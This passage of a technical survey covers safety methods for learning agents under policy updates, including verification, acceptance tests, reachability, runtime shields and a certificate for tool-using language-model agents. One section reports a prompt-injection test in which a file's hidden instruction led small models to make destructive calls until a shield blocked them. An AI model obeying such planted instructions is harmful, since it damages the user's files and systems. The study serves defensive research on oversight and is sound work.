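On Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but one such state on the agent's route is enough to end the episode in a hole. The spread across seeds is consistent with each agent being either always safe or never safe, with one in ten safe after plain fine-tuning and six in ten with EWC. With only ten seeds, EWC's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. SafeAdapt's rate of 1.00 doesn't depend on the number of seeds, because the proof covers each one.

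Poisoned Apple shows the opposite pattern. The fine-tuned agents would have made mistakes in 7% of the critical states but never entered those states in the test episodes. A developer who watched only complete episodes would have seen no loss of safety. SafeAdapt preserved safety here, but the reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after plain fine-tuning.

On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe throughout. It learned the second task every time on grids of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 squares, but only 88% of the time at 8 × 8. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that is good at the new task.

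These worlds are so small that a simpler method would also work. An 8 × 8 grid has only 64 squares, so after each update a program could run the network on every critical state and check which action it chooses. This check is exact, takes a fraction of a second and accepts safe policies outside the box. A box would be most useful when there are too many states to list, but the first assumption excludes those cases. The policies were also small, with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons, so the tests don't show how quickly the box shrinks in deeper networks. Anisimov and colleagues leave that question to later work.

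A box still has an advantage when nobody will be able to repeat the check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a model with a certified box, so that customers could fine-tune the model without removing its safe behaviour.

Boxes already exist for much larger models, but they certify a different property, that the updated weights still round to the released ones. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works with language models that store each weight as a 4-bit code. Many nearby values round to the same code, and the method keeps each weight within the range of values that share its original code. Rounding the updated weights therefore recovers the released file exactly. In two separate runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, all 6.9 billion constrained weights returned to their original codes after each of six updates.

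The unrounded model that users would interact with can still behave differently from the tested version. Over one cycle of updates, its score on a test of common-sense reasoning fell by 13.7 points. In another case, training had gone wrong before the method moved the weights into the box, and the model was useless even though every weight was within its limits. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that an operator can always restore the tested version, not that the tests still apply to the updated one.

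### Verifying again after each update

If no certified box is large enough, the developer can verify each new policy before installing it. Verifiers for neural networks prove statements of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". For the steering car, the developer can use one to prove that |x + u| is at most 0.9 for every x from −1 to 1. This is the action constraint from the previous section with λ = 0, so proving it again for each update keeps the lane invariant however much the policy changes.

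*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives an example of how a verifier reaches such a proof. A small network must keep its output between −2 and 12 for all inputs from −5 to 3. Interval bounds put the output between 0 and 13, which is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the inputs at −1. The bounds for the two halves are 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, both within the limits. The verifier spends most of its computing time finding good splits and calculating bounds for each piece.

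After an update, Wei and Liu keep the old splits and recalculate only the bounds. They also use an interval network, in which an interval replaces each weight. If the interval network satisfies the requirement, so does every ordinary network whose weights lie within the intervals. The verifier can therefore skip the calculation until an update moves a weight outside its interval, when it builds new intervals around the current weights.

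SafeAdapt's certified box stays around the original policy, which limits the policy's total change. Wei and Liu's box moves with the learner and can travel any distance, but the verifier checks each new position against the same fixed requirement, so small losses of safety can't add up unnoticed.

They tested the method on a network that predicts human movement, with four layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and on an image classifier. The intervals were five times as wide as the largest change in a single update. The average times per update were:

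| Network | From scratch | Old splits reused | Interval network added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, all layers updated | 11.6 s | 3.9 s | 0.43 s |
| Movement, last layer updated | 11.4 s | 3.9 s | 0.38 s |
| Image classifier | 74.8 s | 24.3 s | 7.8 s |

When only the last layer changed, storing the results for the earlier layers cut the time further, to 0.12 seconds, about 94 times faster than starting from scratch. But with or without these shortcuts, the verifier could prove the requirement for only about 94% of possible inputs to the movement network. A safety case would need more computing time or another form of protection for the remaining 6%.

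*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a method that reuses the old proof and produces a complete proof or a counterexample. It splits on neurons as well as inputs. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. When the verifier can't determine which case applies, its bounds are loose, so it bounds the two cases separately and splits again where necessary. This produces a tree of cases, and the proof is complete when the bounds are tight enough at the end of every branch.

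In the paper's small example, the original proof took nine bound calculations. Four of these failed and led to further splits, so the new proof needs only five if it starts from the ends of the old branches. IVAN also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds, which reduces the number of calculations to three.

The ends of the branches cover every case whatever the weights are, so reusing an unsuitable tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

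Ugare and colleagues tested networks with between 300 and 9,508 neurons. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. However, the updates in these tests only rounded the weights to fewer digits and involved no further training.

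IVAN was also tested on larger changes, made by altering every weight at random. With changes of 2%, it was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on the five image networks. With changes of 5%, it was slower than verifying from scratch on one of the five, and with changes of 10%, it was slower on four. Slow policy change helps here too, because an old proof is most useful when the network has changed very little.

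*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, presents Olive, a method that improves on IVAN by using the old tree to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample and examining those first. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and matched its speed when the network was safe. A learner that proposes many bad updates would benefit most, since one counterexample is enough to reject an update.

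*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses work between different questions about the same network. The verifier records combinations of neuron states that can't occur and skips them in later, narrower questions, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. A change in the weights could make those combinations possible, so the method does not carry over to an updated policy.

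*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines templates, regions of a network's intermediate values that the verifier has already proved safe. If the values for a new question fall inside a template, the verifier can stop. A template has to be wide enough to cover many questions but narrow enough to be provable. Das and colleagues find that for some networks no small set of templates meets both requirements. Their tool, FastCert, predicts whether templates will help and uses them only if so. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

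Network size is the main obstacle to re-verifying a system such as Cursor Tab after each update. The largest network in IVAN's tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons, while the language models that companies update today have billions of parameters. Speed is less of an obstacle, because Cursor Tab produces a new policy every two hours or so and even the slowest of Wei and Liu's checks took little more than a minute.

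### Statistical acceptance tests

For a policy that is too large to verify, the developer can require each update to pass a statistical test. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh described the standard form of this test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The developer sets a required level of performance and a confidence level. The algorithm uses one part of the available data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. It installs the candidate only if this bound reaches the required level, and otherwise keeps the current policy.

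The second part has to be separate because a learner that compares hundreds of candidates will find some that look good by luck, and checking them against the same data can't reveal the mistake.

The algorithm can test a candidate policy without running it, by reweighting episodes from the current policy. If the candidate is twice as likely as the current policy to produce an episode, that episode counts double. The weights can become extreme in long episodes, and a few episodes then dominate the estimate. This happens for the same reason that the ratio bound in SPoRt grows exponentially. The alternative is to run the candidate in a simulator or a limited trial.

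Suppose the developer runs each candidate 1,000 times and wants at most 10% of runs to be unsafe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for such cases. With N runs and an error rate of β, the observed unsafe rate must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below the limit. For β = 5% this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the candidate passes if at most 6.1% of its runs are unsafe.

One such test accepts a bad candidate at most 5% of the time. But if twenty bad candidates face independent tests, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The developer can keep this chance to at most 5% by limiting each test's error rate to 5%/20 = 0.25%. This works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

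Dividing the budget costs less than one might expect, because the margin depends only on the logarithm of the error rate:

| Tests sharing a 5% budget | Error allowed per test | Margin with 1,000 runs | Highest unsafe rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.9 points | 6.1% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5.5 points | 4.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.00125% | 7.5 points | 2.5% |

Four thousand tests, about a year's worth at Cursor Tab's pace, need a margin less than twice as large as the margin for a single test. To keep the single-test margin, each test would need about 3,800 runs instead of 1,000.

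If the number of updates has no limit, the developer can give test number i an error rate of 5%/(i(i + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%. The infinite series of error rates adds up to 5%. Li and colleagues use a similar series for their model estimates.

Each test still needs fresh data. If the learner is given the results and retested on the same runs, its policy can gradually fit those runs. A smaller error rate does not account for this if it was calculated for a single fixed candidate. The developer should also compare every candidate with the same fixed limit, not with its predecessor, so that small losses can't add up.

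If the certificate for a box of policies uses the worst result of any policy in the box on each data point, a single test of the average of those results covers every later update inside the box. The data must not be used to choose the box, and they must represent the conditions the agent will meet. If conditions change after installation, the certificate may no longer hold. Acceptance tests have the same weakness, so operators also test continuously during operation.

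### Approving a range of updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future updates to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalized its guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should describe the planned updates, explain how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The updates must keep the device within its intended use. If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it can install them without a new submission. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues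 present their certified boxes as a way to meet the FDA's demand that updates be shown to be safe in advance, but the guidance does not require a mathematical proof. A manufacturer can instead commit to acceptance criteria beforehand and test each update against them.

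## Reachability analysis when the policy is not fixed

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach. If it assumes a fixed policy, its result applies only to that policy, and developers have to repeat it for every update, as they do an acceptance test. An analysis that covers every policy the agent might adopt stays valid while the agent learns.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

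The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in after a given number of steps, under the allowed policies and disturbances. In the steering example, suppose the car starts in the middle of its lane with a gain of 0.05. In the first step, the wind can move it up to 0.1 either way. Each later step multiplies the largest possible distance from the middle by 0.95 and adds 0.1.

| Step | Furthest from the middle, k = 0.05 | Furthest from the middle, k = 0.5 |
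|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

With the weak gain, the forward set first passes the limit at step 14. With a gain of 0.5, it never extends beyond 0.2.

The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can be in a target set, here the unsafe states, at the end of a given period. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from the backward reachable tube, which contains the states from which the system can enter the target set at some point during the period. Safety analysis normally needs the tube, because the set can miss cases where the system becomes unsafe and recovers before the period ends, such as a car leaving its lane and returning.

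At k = 0.05, the tube grows inwards from the lane's edges and covers the whole lane after 14 steps. Wang and Axehill's procedure removed the same states round by round. When the tube stops growing, the states outside it form the largest invariant set in the safe region.

### Allowing for other policies

For the policy with gain k = 0.5, reachability analysis bounds the car's position to within 0.2 of the middle. If each update lowers the gain by 0.01, the gain is 0.05 after 45 updates, and that bound no longer holds.

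One remedy is to analyse a range of policies. For gains from 0.1 to 0.5, the weakest gain always allows the largest next distance, so the forward set approaches 1 but never passes it. The calculation has to let the policy change at every step, because studying the matrices A₁ and A₂ separately would miss the growth that comes from alternating them.

The other remedy is to ignore the policy and take the worst case over all actions, which can be far too pessimistic. With k = 0.5, the car's corrections inside the lane are at most 0.5. If a correction of that size could occur in any state, the car could move 0.6 per step and leave the lane at the second step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) criticises earlier methods for similarly assuming that a neural network might produce its most extreme outputs in every state.

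*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes both kinds of set. It first finds the states from which some allowed action leads to the target, then narrows that set using bounds on the network's output. In the steering example, a correction of up to 0.5 and the wind could together take the car out of the lane from any position beyond 0.4. Under the policy with k = 0.5, the car would not leave the lane from any position in it. The larger set remains valid after any policy update that keeps corrections within 0.5, while the smaller one is valid only for the policy used to compute it.

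Taking the worst case over actions becomes useful once the allowed actions depend on the state. For example, enforcing the earlier constraint |x + u| ≤ 0.9 keeps the car in its lane under every policy.

A failed analysis can also help to correct the policy. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) turns failed multi-step analyses into constraints for repairing the controller. Its controllers take a single action throughout each box of states, which makes it much easier to calculate which states can be reached from each box.

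### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which the right actions can still keep the system safe. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the unsafe region and the disturbance tries to force it in. The score is the smallest safety margin during the game.

Suppose the car that can change only its sideways speed, by at most 0.1 per step, also faces a wind that can change that speed by up to 0.02 per step. If the car is moving outwards at 0.3 and brakes fully against the worst wind, it travels another 0.3 + 0.22 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.72. From a position of 0.2 it reaches 0.92, so its smallest margin is 0.08. From 0.3 it reaches 1.02, so its smallest margin is −0.02.

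The value function V gives this smallest margin for every state when both players play optimally. The backward tube consists of the states where V is zero or negative. The disturbance can respond to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that a real disturbance such as wind doesn't react to the controller, but the game includes this rule because, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for it.

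In continuous time, let g(x) be the margin in state x and τ the time remaining. The value function starts as V(0, x) = g(x) and satisfies

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} = 0, with H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

Here f is the system's velocity, u is the action and d is the disturbance. H is the rate at which V changes along the system's path when the controller takes the best action and the disturbance is the worst response to it. The equation keeps V at or below g, because the smallest margin over a period that includes the present cannot exceed the present margin. If the smallest margin is still to come, V is below g and changes with τ at the rate H.

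This equation includes the actions available to the agent but not its policy. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) notes that a system that starts outside the tube can take any action, provided the safety action takes over at the tube's boundary. A learner can therefore change its policy at any speed. If the learner acts in discrete steps, the safety action has to take over one step earlier, when the proposed action could lead into the tube.

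The standard method stores V on a grid, so the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, as they do for grid checks of invariant sets. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* says the method is usually limited to fewer than six coordinates. With 50 points per coordinate and a millisecond per point, the calculation for a ten-dimensional system would take about three million years.

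### Updating the safe set when the disturbances change

The tube depends on the assumed limit on the disturbance, but not on the policy. If the wind in the last example can change the car's speed by 0.05 instead of 0.02, the car needs a distance of 1.05 to stop instead of 0.72. It then has to start braking at −0.05, before it crosses the middle of the lane, instead of at 0.28.

Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, let an agent learn its policy and its disturbance limits at the same time. Their simulated quadcopter repeats four steps:

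1. It measures the difference between its actual and predicted motion in the states it visits.
2. It uses Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function together with its uncertainty, to calculate a 99.7% range for the disturbance in each state.
3. If the measurements fall outside the old range, it retreats to a smaller part of the old safe set, where the old assumptions still hold.
4. It computes a new value function, starting from the old one, and then moves freely in the new safe set.

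Starting from the old solution is called a warm start. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proved that, once the calculation converges, a warm start never marks an unsafe state as safe. The result is also exact if the old value function was nowhere too low. This holds when the wind gets stronger, because the old function was then too optimistic. When the wind weakens, the old function may be too low, and the calculation can converge to a safe set that is smaller than necessary. In the extreme case, the old solution marks every state as unsafe, so no action leads to a state marked safe and the calculation may never find a safe state.

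The 2021 method adds two more shortcuts for a ten-dimensional quadcopter. Near hover, the system splits into two four-dimensional parts and one two-dimensional part, which the method can solve separately without losing accuracy. The method also solves each part on a coarse grid before refining the answer.

| Method | Time to update the safe set |
|---|---|
| Split into three parts | 3.1 hours |
| Split, with a warm start | 22 minutes |
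| Split, with a warm start and a coarse grid first | 2 minutes |

When the rest of the quadcopter's software was running too, an update took 3.3 minutes on average. A simpler two-dimensional quadcopter spent about 15 minutes learning to follow a vertical path, with the safety controller overriding it at the edges of the safe set. When a simulated fan came on, the new method updated the set in 0.71 seconds, while computing it from scratch took 2.43 seconds. The measurements showed that the wind was pushing the quadcopter away from the ground, so the new set allowed it to fly low again.

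*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* points out that when disturbances grow or an obstacle appears, the system may already be in a newly unsafe state, so even a fast update can come too late. In physical tests with a fan in a narrow passage, a quadcopter that updated its safe set got through in nine out of ten trials, while one that assumed still air failed every time. The researchers simulated the wind sensor and had fitted the wind limits for each fan speed beforehand.

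Borquez and colleagues avoid the delay by solving the problem in advance for a range of conditions. They treat a condition such as wind strength as an extra coordinate that stays constant, and the agent looks up the set for the current value. In one simulation, a vehicle's maximum turning rate suddenly halved while it was avoiding a pursuer. The vehicle collided when it used the old set and narrowly escaped when it used the updated one. The failure had put it in an unsafe state, and it escaped only because its turning rate happened to recover later.

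*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the same idea to racing, with track shape, friction and disturbance strength as the conditions. The calculation holds them fixed over each predicted run, so it doesn't cover a change in friction partway through.

### Learned value functions

Adding conditions as coordinates soon makes a grid impractical, so Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach, a method that trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen points. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that this training penalises errors in either direction equally, so the learned V is often too high and some unsafe states count as safe.

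ConDR trains the network to keep ∂V/∂τ − H at or below −ε everywhere, whereas the original equation allows it to reach zero. The exact solution of this stricter problem never overstates the true value and understates it by at most ετ. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof doesn't apply to the network.

In a six-dimensional model of two aircraft, ConDR lowered the rate at which unsafe states were misclassified as safe from 1.2% to 0.06%. Givens and colleagues then started flights from states known to be safe and used a trained adversary to steer the pursuing aircraft. The collision rate was 16% with no safety controller, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. With an exact value function, there should have been almost no collisions, so a low error rate over all states is poor evidence of safety against an opponent that exploits the errors. The margin ε did protect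 against model mismatch. The collision rate stayed at its usual level until the aircraft's speeds differed from those in the model by roughly ε, for example 10% for ε = 0.10.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate learned value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Such methods can handle far larger systems than grid methods can, but without the grid methods' guarantee.

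### A certificate for tool-using agents

A software agent that works through tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a message, has no equation of motion. Some of its calls are irreversible, and its operator may replace the underlying language model every few months. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) shows how to bound such an agent's risk using only records of past activity and some knowledge of the tools. Baheri and Wei place a shield, which blocks forbidden calls, between the agent and its tools, then calculate the highest probability with which any agent behind the shield could cause irreversible harm during one task.

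The analysis first replaces the agent's full transcript with a few true-or-false facts. In a file-system test, these record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write files, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already made a destructive call. Each combination of values is an abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, ends the task safely and hands control to a person. Software can check facts like these reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that other facts, such as whether a message contains personal information, need a judge that can make mistakes.

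The method rests on four assumptions:

- The probabilities of the next abstract state depend only on the current abstract state and the action.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- HALT is always available and always safe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

The software next estimates the transition probabilities from logs by counting, for each pair of state and action, how often each next state followed. Ordinary confidence bounds don't apply if the number of records depends on the outcomes, which can happen, for example, when an agent abandons a tool after it fails. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each pair before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n outcomes, they allow every probability distribution over the possible next states.

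With enough records, they allow every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √((2/n) · ln((2^m − 2)R/δ)).

Here m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs to estimate, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one confidence set excludes the true probabilities. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes and misfired in 12% of 1,000 records. With 50 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is 0.123. Raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so each can change by at most half of β. The true misfire rate could therefore be up to 6.2 percentage points higher, or 18.2%. Four times as many records would halve this margin.

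The engineers have to list the possible next states themselves, and the guarantee is valid only if the list is complete. Including unnecessary states only makes the bound looser.

Worst-case value iteration then works backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, the risk in any other state where the task is still running is

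V_k(s) = max over allowed actions a, and over allowed distributions q, of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′).

The formula assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous permitted action and that the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs. For example, suppose a call has at most a 1% chance of causing harm and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Over ten steps, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. If the operator accepts a risk of at most 5%, the shield has to forbid the call, even if the current agent would never make it more than once.

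Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, this bound holds for every agent that stays behind the shield. An agent's risk at any step is an average over the actions it might take, so it cannot exceed the risk of the worst permitted action, whatever the agent has read, remembered or learned. The operator can therefore replace the model, or let it learn during a task, without a variation budget or a new calculation. The bound also covers dangerous switching between policies, as with A₁ and A₂, because the worst case at each step includes every possible order.

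The software builds the shield by permitting every action, then forbidding one at a time until the risk is within the limit. It favours removals that lower the risk most while taking away little that a normal agent would use, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. It always ends with a valid shield, because permitting only HALT reduces the risk to zero.

With this method, the software can use the same logs to choose the shield and certify it, whereas an acceptance test needs separate data. The confidence sets describe the environment, so if they contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every shield at once.

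### Testing the bound on a grid

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a task where they could calculate the true risk. An agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and the nine squares in the middle are unsafe. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and the task lasts at most 16 steps. Without a shield, the most dangerous agent reaches the unsafe squares almost every time.

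A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 0.072, under a limit of 0.10. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An agent that always chose the most dangerous permitted move reached the unsafe squares at a rate of 0.010 over 40,000 episodes, close to the exact figure. A competent agent and a random one both had rates of 0.000.

Most of the gap between 0.072 and 0.009 comes from uncertainty about the probabilities. For the same shield, the certified risk was 0.189 with 3,000 episodes and 0.023 with 120,000. When Baheri and Wei repeated the whole procedure on 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk was always within both the certified bound and the limit. Larger datasets led to riskier shields because the software could permit more actions and still meet the limit. The average true risk was 0.002 with 2,500 episodes and 0.008 with 12,000.

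The bound applies to a single task. An agent with a 0.9% risk on each of 100 independent tasks would have about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once.

### Five shields built from the same logs

In the file-system test, an agent has to get confirmation and then change a production file. Certain sequences of calls cause irreversible harm. Baheri and Wei built five kinds of shield from logs of 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never used these sequences, and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

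| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Treat observed frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certify only the logged agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Worst case over confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield that treated observed frequencies as exact probabilities gave every unseen hazard a probability of zero, so it forbade nothing. The certificate for the logged agent was correct for that agent but gave no protection against a different one. Because the analysis assumed a frozen policy, the certificate stayed the same when replacing the agent raised the risk from 0 to 1.

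The worst-case method had no record of harm either, but it treated missing data as a reason for caution. It forbade about four of the 96 pairs, and the competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

### Seven controllers, including attacked ones

Baheri and Wei then tested seven controllers with the same shield, which was built from the scripted agent's logs. One controller was the scripted agent. The other six came from running three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, both with and without randomness in their choices. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, a file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to do something destructive, an attack known as prompt injection.

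When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but the shield ended the task on the fourth block in a row. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models without randomness.

| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
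| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded episodes. This result alone puts each controller's true harm rate below about 2% with 95% confidence, and the average rate below 0.29%. The theorem gives stronger assurance because it also covers untested agents.

Without the shield, the largest model caused harm in 31 of the 39 episodes in which it was attacked, and in none of the others. With the shield, the attack could still change what the model tried to do, but the destructive call never ran. The models are small by current standards, but the theorem would also cover much stronger ones if the abstract states and listed outcomes include every route to harm.

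Baheri and Wei also checked whether their abstract states left out relevant history, by testing whether the next state still depended on the previous one once the current state and action were known. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid, or in any of the 15 in the file-system experiment. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, they found dependence in four of seven pairs. The test can reveal a bad abstraction but cannot prove that one is good, and history that the facts miss can add to the true risk at every step.

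### Forbidden actions and lost tasks

A certificate that covers every agent has to forbid actions that a particular agent would have used safely. On the grid, the shield forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged data instead of a number of records fixed in advance. The software also removes actions one at a time without checking every combination, so it may forbid more than it needs to.

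*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for its shield, which also relies on a learned set of possible environments. The shield permits only safe policies, including every policy that is safe in all of those environments. That method gathers its data from a simulator, whereas Baheri and Wei use whatever data the agent's ordinary logs contain.

The shield's effect on task completion depends on what the agent does after a refusal. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model often went back for the confirmation and finished the task, so its success rate rose. This recovery would have been impossible if the shield had ended the task at the first forbidden call. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call, so all of its tasks ended in a halt.

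An agent that keeps learning may lose more performance to a shield than an agent with a fixed policy. It might find a better method that uses an action its earlier policy never took in the same state. If that action could lead to harm, the shield blocks it, so the logs don't record what it would have done. More logs from the shielded agent therefore can't show that the action is safe. The operator would need data from a simulator or a supervised trial, and would then have to compute a new shield.

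## Runtime monitors that override unsafe actions

The steering car stays in its lane under every policy if a runtime monitor enforces the constraint |x + u| ≤ 0.9 at every step. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the running agent against a specification. Monitors differ in what they do when the policy proposes an unsafe action.

### Reporting, correcting and switching

Suppose learning has lowered the gain to k = 0.05 and the car is at 0.96. The policy proposes u = −0.05 × 0.96 = −0.048, which would bring the car to 0.912 before the wind acts. The strongest wind could then push it to 1.012, just outside the lane.

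| Type of monitor | Action executed | Worst next position |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the problem | −0.048 | 1.012 |
| Corrects the action | −0.060 | 1.000 |
| Switches to a backup with k = 0.5 | −0.480 | 0.580 |

A reporting monitor records a violation but does not block the action. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that most methods for monitoring software judge only the events so far. For a learning agent in the physical world, responding only after a violation can be too late.

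A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent executes it. The version in the table, often called a safety filter, chooses the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. At 0.96, the permitted corrections run from −1.86 to −0.06, so the filter changes a proposed correction of −0.048 to −0.06.

In the simplex design, a monitor hands control to a backup controller, a simple policy that engineers trust, when an action is unsafe. Hamilton and colleagues trace the design to a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University. The monitor doesn't have to calculate the nearest safe action, as a filter does, but switching to the backup disturbs the task more. In this example, the backup's correction is eight times as large as the filter's.

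Some systems combine the two responses. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) search for a safe action close to the proposed one and use a fallback policy if the search fails.

### Shield synthesis

Many rules apply to sequences of steps, unlike the car's constraint, which applies to one step at a time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

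They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula G(level < 100) forbids overflowing, and

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. The software then builds the shield before learning starts:

1. It turns the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. In this case the automaton tracks how long the valve has kept its setting.
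2. It combines the automaton with a coarse model of the environment, which engineers supply. The model must allow everything that the real tank can do, but it needs no probabilities.
3. It treats the result as a game in which the environment chooses the next water level and the agent chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. It finds the winning region, the states from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.
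5. It permits an action only if every possible result is in the winning region.

The finished shield enforces two thresholds that the engineers did not write into the rules. It does not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres, which would bring 94 litres to the forbidden 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve may open again.

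Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

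Building a shield in advance means storing whether each action is allowed in every reachable state, which is impractical for large systems. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that analyses only the next few steps while the agent runs. Its computing time has no guaranteed limit, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for the analysis to finish.

### Model predictive shielding

A monitor can also avoid storing a safe set by simulating a backup controller, as in the method by Yun and colleagues. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) describes how a shield can use this simulation. At every step, the shield predicts where the policy's action would lead and simulates the backup controller from there. If the backup controller could still bring the system safely to its small invariant set, the agent executes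 the policy's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action.

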